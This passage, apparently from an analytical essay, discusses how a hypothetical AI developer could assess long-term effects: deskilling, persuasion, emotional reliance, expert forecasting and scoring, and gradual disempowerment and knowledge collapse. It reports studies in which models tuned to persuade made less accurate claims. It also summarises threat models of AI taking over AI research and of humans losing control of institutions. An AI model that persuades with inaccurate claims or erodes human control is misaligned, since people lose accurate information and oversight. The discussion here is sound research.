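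A newer Norwegian study doesn't confirm the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which is a rougher measure than counting adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
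|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group had changed significantly by the end. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but the improvement didn't last after the results were adjusted for differences between patients. This study also lacks a comparison group, and its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points. The Polish doctors also kept switching between days with AI and days without, which may affect attention differently from giving it up altogether. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, 2025) even found that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but they studied only six doctors.

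The evidence for deskilling in medicine is therefore thin and mixed. Even if the Polish decline is real, patients may not be worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which using AI raised detection by 8.1 points, more than the doctors in their own study lost when working without it. A hospital that always used AI could still detect more than it did before adopting it, provided the system rarely failed and the doctors' weaker unaided skill didn't also lower their results with AI. An assessment should report the gain with AI, the loss without it, and how often people have to work without the tool.

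### Judgement and persuasion

Writing an essay requires people to decide what they think, so it comes closer to judgement than a maths exercise does. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write short essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Activity in different parts of the brain was most closely linked in those working without tools and least closely linked in those using ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

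Headlines about damaged brains went far beyond the study's findings. Less brain activity is to be expected during an easier task, just as people think less about arithmetic when they use a calculator. The study's evidence for a lasting effect comes from a fourth session, in which some ChatGPT users had to write without it. Only 18 people in total returned for that session. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the comparison group had practised. In a published comment, Miloš Stanković and colleagues criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results. The failure to remember one's own essay is the more useful finding, and other researchers could test it cheaply with a few hundred people.

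People can also stop judging for themselves because an AI persuades them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on this, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use particular strategies made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

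The participants were paid to have a conversation they might otherwise have ended, so the effects in daily life could be smaller. But each person had only one conversation, with a model they had no reason to trust. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for years, and has usually found it right about tax and cooking, might be much easier to persuade, and an experiment this short cannot test that.

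### Emotional reliance

Talking to a chatbot regularly might make people more sociable or less so. A trial published in 2025 by OpenAI and MIT's Media Lab addresses part of this question. Cathy Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal conversations, practical ones or any topic they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

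The assigned conditions made fairly small differences. People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose any topic, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. The voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but less so among heavy users. The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end.

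But the researchers didn't assign how much each person used ChatGPT. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or loneliness and heavy use may each make the other worse. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it can't show whether they would have been better off without it. Average use was only about five minutes a day, far less than the widower's use in an evening. To study people like him, researchers would need to recruit heavy users and randomly offer some of them a way to cut down, such as a daily limit or a weekly social club.

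### From weeks to decades

Effects don't continue at their initial rate, and short studies provide almost no evidence about where they level off. If the Sierra Leone gain of 0.26 SD in eight weeks continued at the same rate, it would reach 1.3 SD over a 40-week school year and almost 8 SD over six years of secondary school, which is impossible. If the Polish doctors' adenoma detection rate kept falling by six percentage points every three months, it would reach zero after little more than a year.

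In the persuasion experiment, only 36% to 42% of the initial change in opinion remained after a month. In an earlier experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Developers therefore can't apply a single rate of decay, even to persuasion alone.

Other effects may build up over time. Strömberg and colleagues examined the records of 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county over 30 months, during which the share using AI rose from almost none to about 80%. They compared pupils who started using AI with pupils who never did. After about six months, the AI users' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Their losses on the university and high-school entrance exams, which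 cover several years of work, took about two years to reach their full size of 18% and 24%, so a six-month study would have missed most of them.

The losses came mainly from the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework faster than any pupil working alone could, which suggests they were handing it over to AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as before lost little. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that losses also rose with use, from about 5% for pupils who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

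These effects are very large and should be treated cautiously. Pupils chose whether to use AI, and reported afterwards when they had started. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* points out that a parent leaving to work in another city might lead a child both to start using AI and to do worse at school. Such events probably explain only a small part of the result, because users and non-users had almost identical scores before the users started, and falls of this size were very rare among non-users. The evidence on entrance exams is weaker because pupils sit each one only once. The two-year figures also rest on the few pupils who started early. Across all AI users who took these exams in 2025, the average loss was about 5% to 7%.

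*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another long panel. It used ten years of records of students' maths practice and found that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained. Neither panel is a randomised trial, but both capture what students do with AI when nobody has planned the lesson, which the tutor trials exclude.

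People also adapt. Among Chinese pupils, the loss after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers had learned to avoid the worst habits. A forecast based on the 2023 figure would already be too pessimistic. If the decline continued at the same pace, the loss would disappear by around 2030, but Strömberg and colleagues think substantial barriers remain.

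The tools change even faster than the people. Both the Maryland tutor and the assistant in the programmer experiment ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Google replaced its model with a newer one during the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial. In Tennessee, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, and later redesigned it further because so few pupils had asked for help. Better models could explain more clearly, or they could leave learners with even less to do. A programmer who now gives an agent a whole day's work may not see the code, so the 2026 quiz results could understate the loss of skill. The results could also be irrelevant if nobody needs that skill any more.

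A trial compares users with non-users while most other things stay the same, so its results may not hold once everyone uses the tool. Contractor and Reyes warn that their experiment doesn't show what widespread adoption would do. In entrance exams, for example, a pupil who learns less while classmates carry on as before may lose a university place. If all pupils learn less, the number of places stays the same and most pupils keep their rank, so the main harm is that the whole generation knows less, not that individual careers suffer. The effect could also be smaller than a trial suggests if schools respond by moving graded work into the classroom.

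Studies of friendship have a similar problem. If one person in a village spends every evening with a chatbot, the neighbours can still invite him over, but if half the village does, even those who never use AI will find fewer people at the pub. A trial that randomises individuals can't detect this effect because the non-users live in the same village and are affected too.

### A study that a developer could run

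Fennimore could narrow some of these gaps by following trainee accountants for five years and testing them every year without AI. Their ordinary work wouldn't be enough to show whether they were learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers on an open practice website from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to supervised contests that ban AI. Two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if just one of them is learning from it, and only a test without AI helps to tell them apart.

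Fennimore could randomise how its model works in different firms. In half of the firms, the model would do whatever the trainee asked. In the other half, it would ask for the trainee's own attempt first and then correct it. This would measure the effect of a choice that Fennimore controls. Keeping half the trainees away from AI for five years wouldn't be realistic, because their firms would buy a rival's model. To estimate the effect of AI itself, Fennimore could give the same tests to trainees just before the release, and to some whose firms were still waiting for access.

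The yearly test should have at least three parts:

- preparing a set of accounts unaided
- finding the errors in accounts that an AI has prepared
- doing a harder job with the current model

If trainees get worse at the first part but better at the others, the profession may simply be changing. A decline in the second part would be more serious, because those trainees couldn't supervise the system they rely on.

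The study would have to be large. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD with 80% probability takes about 1,570 people in each group. Because trainees at the same firm tend to resemble one another, recruiting 20 from each firm could roughly double that to 3,060. If a tenth of them dropped out each year for five years, Fennimore would need to start with about 5,200 trainees from 260 firms in each group. At an assumed $500 per person per test, this would cost about $5 million a year. Anthropic's proposed rules on catastrophic risk would apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and $5 million is 1% of that.

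Fennimore should also recruit new trainees every year. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether skills fell in the third year because people had used AI for three years or because that year's model was different. With yearly recruitment, it could compare third-year and first-year trainees using the same model, and compare each group with trainees at the same stage in earlier years.

Fennimore would have to keep paying trainees to sit the tests after they had left the profession, and ask them why they left. If it tested only trainees who went on to qualify, it would miss the people whom AI had harmed most. Yao's results suggest that qualifying rounds without AI admit the programmers who learned with its help and exclude those who let it replace their practice.

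To learn what happens when everyone uses the model, Fennimore could randomise whole towns, offering early access to every accountancy firm in some towns and to none in others. It could then measure effects on non-users, such as whether local businesses find more errors in their accounts and whether fewer school-leavers choose accounting. The comparison would work only for a year or two, until the other towns got the model, and it would miss some of the ways the profession adjusts nationally.

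## Expert forecasts and how their accuracy is scored

Even a five-year study of trainees would provide no direct evidence about accounting jobs in fifteen years, so Fennimore would have to rely partly on people's judgement for that page. Experts who speak freely tend to say things like "AI will transform accountancy", which nobody can later mark right or wrong. A forecasting panel asks experts precise questions and records their answers as probabilities.

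### How a panel works

Suppose Fennimore wants a forecast of accounting jobs in 2031. A panel would go through five steps:

1. The organisers write a precise question, such as how many people will work as accountants or auditors in the United States.
2. They set a date, such as May 2031.
3. They write a rule for settling the question. The answer could be the figure in the government's annual survey of occupations, with a named group of economists to decide what happens if the survey changes its definition of an accountant.
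4. Each panellist answers with probabilities. A yes-or-no question needs only one. For a quantity, panellists usually give a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the truth has a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 10% chance of exceeding.
5. The organisers pool the answers, usually by taking the median, so that one extreme answer has little influence.

A median forecast can hide disagreement among panellists. If six expect no change in the number of jobs and five expect half the jobs to disappear, the median forecast is no change. Organisers can show the disagreement by also averaging the panellists' probabilities for each possible outcome.

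### What economists expect from AI

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied this method to the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those who didn't, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers to compensate.

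Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 at least as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it handles almost all of the freelance software jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate 47% and the rapid 14%.

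They then made an unconditional forecast that reflected everything they believed, and others that each assumed a particular scenario. The table gives the median answers for 2050.

| Measure | Recent level | Economists, unconditional | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in work or looking for it (labour force participation) | 62% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
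| Workers' share of output | 55% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

In the rapid scenario, the groups forecast growth of around 4% a year, about the US average between 1951 and 1973. No group's median is close to the 18% in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

Part of the fall in participation from 62% to 55% is due to the ageing population rather than AI. To estimate AI's share, Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario as a baseline. Participation falls to 59.2% in that scenario, so they attribute the other 4.2 of the 7 percentage points to AI. That is 60% of the fall, or about 11 million people, which they round down to "roughly half" and 10 million because the calculation is rough. Fennimore could use the same method to separate AI's effect on accounting from other trends, although a world with rapid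 AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

Some of the rapid-scenario answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario itself. The economists expect white-collar work to make up about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, as it does now, even though AI would have surpassed every paralegal and clerical worker twenty years earlier. Slow adoption could explain this. The economists cited it more often than any other reason for expecting only modest growth, and pointed to precedents such as electricity and personal computers. Karger and colleagues raise another possibility, that participants stayed too close to the historical charts on their screens. The pooled probabilities, which may be more informative here than the medians, give about a 14% chance that labour force participation in the rapid scenario will be below 45% in 2050, which would mean tens of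 millions of people leaving the workforce.

The economists also ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change by 2030. Their rankings showed no relationship with the 2023 exposure ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI both start from. Each economist ranked only ten groups of occupations, so a weak relationship could have been missed. Still, a developer that forecast employment from exposure alone would be using a method these economists apparently don't follow.

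### Where the economists disagree

Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because economists disagree about what would happen in a given AI scenario, rather than about how likely each scenario is. Disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounts for 16% of the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounts for 0.3%. Almost all the rest is each economist's own uncertainty.

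The first number is so small because the economists in the survey expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but moving from 7% to 20% raises expected growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%.

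The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would have moderate effects. If they had all expected growth of 18% in the rapid scenario, the same difference in probability would have moved expected growth by about two percentage points. The scenarios are also broad, so two people who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured quite different AI capabilities, and the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because participants' explanations suggest that they pictured similar capabilities.

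The finding is a reason for an assessment to explain how AI capabilities would affect jobs in much more detail than when AGI will arrive. Two economists could agree on when Fennimore's model will pass every accounting exam and still disagree on whether firms will then need half as many accountants or the same number.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Some disagreements disappear once forecasters say which event they mean. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages:

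- Capability: a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: people use the ability in widespread products or ordinary work.
- Societal transformation: the effects become measurable on a large scale, for example in productivity or employment.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages. For example, Fennimore's model might be able to audit a company in 2027, be allowed to sign an audit opinion in 2032, and visibly reduce the number of auditors only in 2038, as older partners retire.

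Wording can shift forecasts by decades, even within one survey. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time needed for adoption explains some of this 69-year gap, but probably not all of it, since employers would have strong reasons to use machines that were better and cheaper at everything.

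The time between stages is also uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to get large productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Sarma and colleagues also point out that very capable AI could help with its own deployment. Fennimore should therefore ask its panel a separate question about each stage, including how long accountancy firms will take to adopt a model that already works.

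### How AI forecasters have done

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI and climate change. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, grades the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had settled. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. They overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

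The median of the pooled forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. But individuals failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. Official job projections have had similar trouble beating trends. Fennimore should publish both simple forecasts alongside its panel's, so that readers can later see whether the panel was more accurate.

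Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better at predicting benchmark results. Epoch AI reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. The table compares some of their median answers with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
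| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmarks measure capability, revenue is a sign of deployment, and public concern is a small part of AI's effect on society. The forecasts were least accurate on revenue and public concern, and the errors went in opposite directions. Two questions are little evidence, but an assessment would depend mostly on questions like these.

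Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also consistently moved earlier. In 2020, the median date on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. This consistency is suspicious because good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision; if they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now.

### A forecast that dated in three months

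The AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. In February 2026, the group compared the scenario with events so far and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised this figure to 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

The group also publishes regular forecasts of when AI will replace a leading company's programmers or researchers. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and felt "somewhat more confident" because they had better methods and evidence.

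Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. From this, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Using even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, they had put the probability of this at under 4%. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

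If Fennimore had based its assessment on the August forecast, the assessment would soon have been out of date. It could reduce this problem by dating every forecast and naming in advance the events that would trigger a revision. It could also publish a separate forecast for each scenario, so that readers can apply their own probabilities. For growth up to 2030, the economists' median forecasts were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' own probabilities gives 2.5%. A reader who, after the November revision, assigns the three scenarios probabilities of 5%, 25% and 70% gets 3.1%.

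This calculation also suggests that faster progress alone wouldn't change economists' forecasts much. Another expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability in February 2026, but Karger and colleagues found little difference in that panel's economic forecasts.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the common version is

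(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", and *o* is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. For a set of questions, the score is the average. In the mathematical olympiad example, a forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84, so both did far worse than a coin toss.

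The Brier score, for which lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose Fennimore's economists think an event has a 20% chance. If they report 20%, their expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04, or 0.16. It rises to 0.20 if they report 0% to reassure investors, and to 0.25 if they report 50% to appear cautious.

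That incentive works only if the developer cares about its score. A reassuring forecast might help Fennimore sell shares now, while the bad score would arrive years later. The score would matter more if customers, regulators or journalists regularly compared developers on it.

### Scoring Amodei's jobs warning

The best-known forecast by an AI developer's chief executive can't be scored. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). "Could" is compatible with any probability above zero. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but by May he was "changing the narrative", according to *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Without a stated probability, outsiders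 can't tell whether he now thinks the losses are less likely or is just describing them differently.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) described as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. Both views can be right, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's warnings cover the five years to May 2030. McCrory's essay is easier to check. *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that he gave his judgement a shelf life of 12 months. The signs to watch for are unemployment rising in exposed occupations relative to others, and human expertise losing value when people work with AI agents.

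The unemployment part of Amodei's warning is easy to turn into a forecasting question because the government publishes the rate every month. The part about entry-level jobs is harder. One possible question is "Will the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 in white-collar jobs be at least 50% lower in May 2030 than in May 2025?" Scorers could settle it with the ADP payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, tracking the same firms throughout and counting management, professional, sales and office occupations as white-collar.

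This wording uses age as only a rough substitute for "entry-level", since it leaves out a 40-year-old who retrains as an accountant. A severe recession could also produce a "yes" even if AI had no effect. The organisers could rule out most recessions by adding a condition that young people's employment in the least exposed occupations falls by less than 10%. Even then, a "yes" would show that the jobs had disappeared, but not why.

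Suppose Fennimore gives this question a probability of 10%, and Tarrant, an invented rival, gives it 60%.

| Outcome in May 2030 | Fennimore's score (forecast 10%) | Tarrant's score (forecast 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, the jobs have at least halved | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| No, they haven't | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Lower scores are better, so Tarrant does better if the jobs halve and Fennimore does better if they don't. But one question can't show which company forecasts better. If the true chance was 30%, Fennimore's forecast was closer, but Tarrant would still score better three times in ten. A fair comparison needs dozens of questions, the same ones for every developer, and an outside body could set them. The questions should also cover different subjects, because forecasts on twenty questions about young office workers in 2030 would mostly be right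 or wrong together and so provide little more information than a forecast on one.

### Questions that take decades to settle

A forecast for 2050 can't be scored in time to help readers who need to decide now whether to believe it. By the time the outcome is known, the forecasters may have retired, Fennimore may no longer exist, and the government may have stopped collecting the figures. There are also no earlier cases of AGI on which forecasters could have built a track record.

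A good short-term record also doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100. Those questions covered only a few years and included many slow-moving trends, so the result doesn't prove that the two skills are unrelated. But it does mean Fennimore couldn't defend its forecast for 2041 by pointing to its panel's good scores for 2027.

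Forecasts can also change what they predict, as Sarma and colleagues note. If Fennimore forecasts a collapse in trainee hiring and the government responds by subsidising trainee posts, the forecast may score badly because it helped prevent the collapse. Fennimore could avoid this by making separate forecasts with and without a subsidy, but only the forecast whose condition occurred could be scored.

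The best substitute is a short-term question to which rival long-term views imply different answers. Suppose Fennimore thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will halve accounting jobs by 2041. It also thinks trainee hiring has a 70% chance of falling by a fifth by 2028 if AI is going to halve those jobs, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If hiring does fall by that much, Fennimore should raise its 30% to 60%. If it doesn't, Fennimore should lower it to about 14%. The 70% and 20% are the weak point, because they are judgements that nobody can test before 2041. But if Fennimore publishes them in advance, it can't decide afterwards that the hiring figures never mattered.

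Panels have begun to ask such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a question about what share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies will have no more than a year's experience in 2026, 2030 and 2040. The median expert expects the share to stay close to its current low level. The same panel has also started repeating old questions, which shows how far opinion has moved in a year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in 2026 the panel was asked again how AI will affect society by 2040. A Senate bill from December 2025 would spend $6 million over five years on prizes for accurate short-term forecasts about AI and work, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*.

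Accurate forecasts can still mislead if they track the wrong indicator. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise until shortly before they collapse, so a panel that forecast accountants' pay correctly every year could be reassured just before the collapse. The share of accounting tasks that firms have handed to AI, or the number of trainees they hire, would probably give an earlier warning.

Forecasting panels have paid much less attention to social and cognitive effects. Karger and colleagues asked about life satisfaction, and the economists expected it to still average between 6.5 and 6.7 out of 10 in 2050 in every scenario. But an average could hide large changes in friendship or skill. Fennimore's yearly tests of trainees would allow a better question: "In 2029, will third-year trainees find fewer errors in AI-prepared accounts than third-year trainees did before the model's release?" Fennimore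 could answer it within three years, provided it had tested third-year trainees before the release.

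## Assessing effects on institutions, shared knowledge and power

Forecasting panels can ask about jobs and growth, which governments measure. There are no comparable statistics on whether AI is making governments less responsive to citizens, or whether a profession still understands its own work. But these could be among the largest effects a developer has, so an assessment has to cover them. To do so, it must rely more on argument, and set out the steps of each argument so that readers can see which one they reject.

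Five areas cover most of the ways AI could change society for generations. AI could do good or harm in each, often without reaching AGI.

| Area | How AI could help | How AI could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Science | Faster discovery of drugs and clean energy | Dangerous technologies that arrive before governments can regulate them |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better translation, and easier ways to check that each side keeps an agreement | New weapons, and military decisions too fast for people to correct |
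| Power and inequality | Growth that reduces poverty | Wealth and political control in fewer hands, perhaps for good |
| Shared knowledge and problem-solving | Earlier warning of epidemics | Persuasive falsehoods, and less trust in reliable sources |
| The values that shape the future | More ability to choose a future deliberately | Competition that makes people give up what they care about, or AI that pursues other goals |

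Fennimore could cover some areas briefly. For war, it could say that an accounting model will probably have little effect and give its reasons. Power and shared knowledge would need much more work, because tax offices, lenders and shareholders use accounts to find out what companies are doing.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them. People do this deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying to, because these systems can't run without human work and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, for example, has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

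Oil states provide some evidence that governments serve people less well when they depend less on them. A government funded by oil revenue has less need to tax its citizens, and so less reason to listen to them. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, although it had strong institutions before it found any. Pensioners are harder to reconcile with the argument, because most don't work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So governments have other reasons to serve people besides needing their labour. Nobody knows how strong those reasons would be on their own, because no modern country has been able to do without almost all of its workers.

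The argument then assumes that AI will replace people in most of these roles, because organisations that keep people where AI is cheaper and better will lose to competitors. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make matters worse, so society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is implausible, given how often people have organised to change the course of a technology. His objection is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but he also expects that the worst disruption may come from social conflict over advanced AI, possibly before it arrives.

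Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate control over institutions to weaken also once institutions need people less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical online post, disagrees, arguing that people would still own the machines even if nobody earned a wage, that AI could invest their money for them, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings. The post accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much, so wealth would become very concentrated.

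*Also very rough response*, a discussion-thread reply by some of the paper's authors, argues that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would have much more to lose if the state stopped protecting them, whereas someone who loses her savings today can still live on her wages. It also questions whether formal power guarantees real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. Another participant replied that English kings hardly lost their power gradually, since one was executed and another deposed. The example therefore shows that a ruler can keep formal power after losing real power, but not that this can happen peacefully or without anyone noticing.

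Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one system to cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from AI could lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made entertainment could persuade people that handing over decisions is sensible. One objection in the critical post is that the systems might keep each other in order, since they start out serving people reasonably well. For example, people with money could pay for culture that was good for them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that culture largely determines what people want to buy. Both effects are possible, and neither side has measured which is stronger.

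The most doubtful claim is that everyone would lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. According to the post, a few dozen people control the leading states and developers. If AI did what its developers intended, these people could ask it for honest warnings and would have every reason to cooperate. The post gives a guess that everyone losing power in such a world is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A reply in defence of the paper is that leaders often serve their institutions more than they control them, and that competition might push them into bad bargains. For instance, a leader might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards.

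Fennimore doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a bookkeeper loses her influence whether it passes to a few executives or to nobody, and the early signs would be much the same. But the assessment should distinguish losing influence from being unable to recover it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Dependence alone doesn't meet that standard, since people depend on electricity but can still vote for a government that would run the grid differently.

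The post also suggests leaving the problem until later, because a gradual change gives people time to understand it and respond. That works only if someone is watching for the change and people can still reverse it.

### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes how a society could lose knowledge even though every individual uses AI sensibly. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and each makes the other more useful. For example, an accountant valuing a client's inventory needs to know both how inventory is valued and what is in the client's warehouse.

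People usually learn general lessons while solving particular problems. When an accountant works out why a client's figures don't add up, she also learns something that she may pass on to colleagues. She does all the work, but most of the benefit of the general lesson goes to other people. If AI tells her what is wrong with the figures, she loses her main reason to investigate, and her colleagues don't get the lesson.

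General knowledge also goes out of date, so people have to keep renewing it. Suppose a profession has 100 units of knowledge, loses a tenth of them each year and adds 10, so the total stays at 100. Suppose also that if the total falls below 40, studying no longer seems worthwhile and everyone stops. The table shows what happens if AI reduces how much people add.

| Units that people add each year | Stock after 10 years | Long-run stock |
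|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 67 | 50 |
| 3 | 54 | 0, after falling below 40 in year 19 |

This example assumes a tipping point, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues derive theirs from people's incentives. In their model, total collapse happens only if AI is accurate enough and people sharply reduce their own effort in response. AI can leave people better off when it is moderately accurate but worse off in the long run when it is very accurate.

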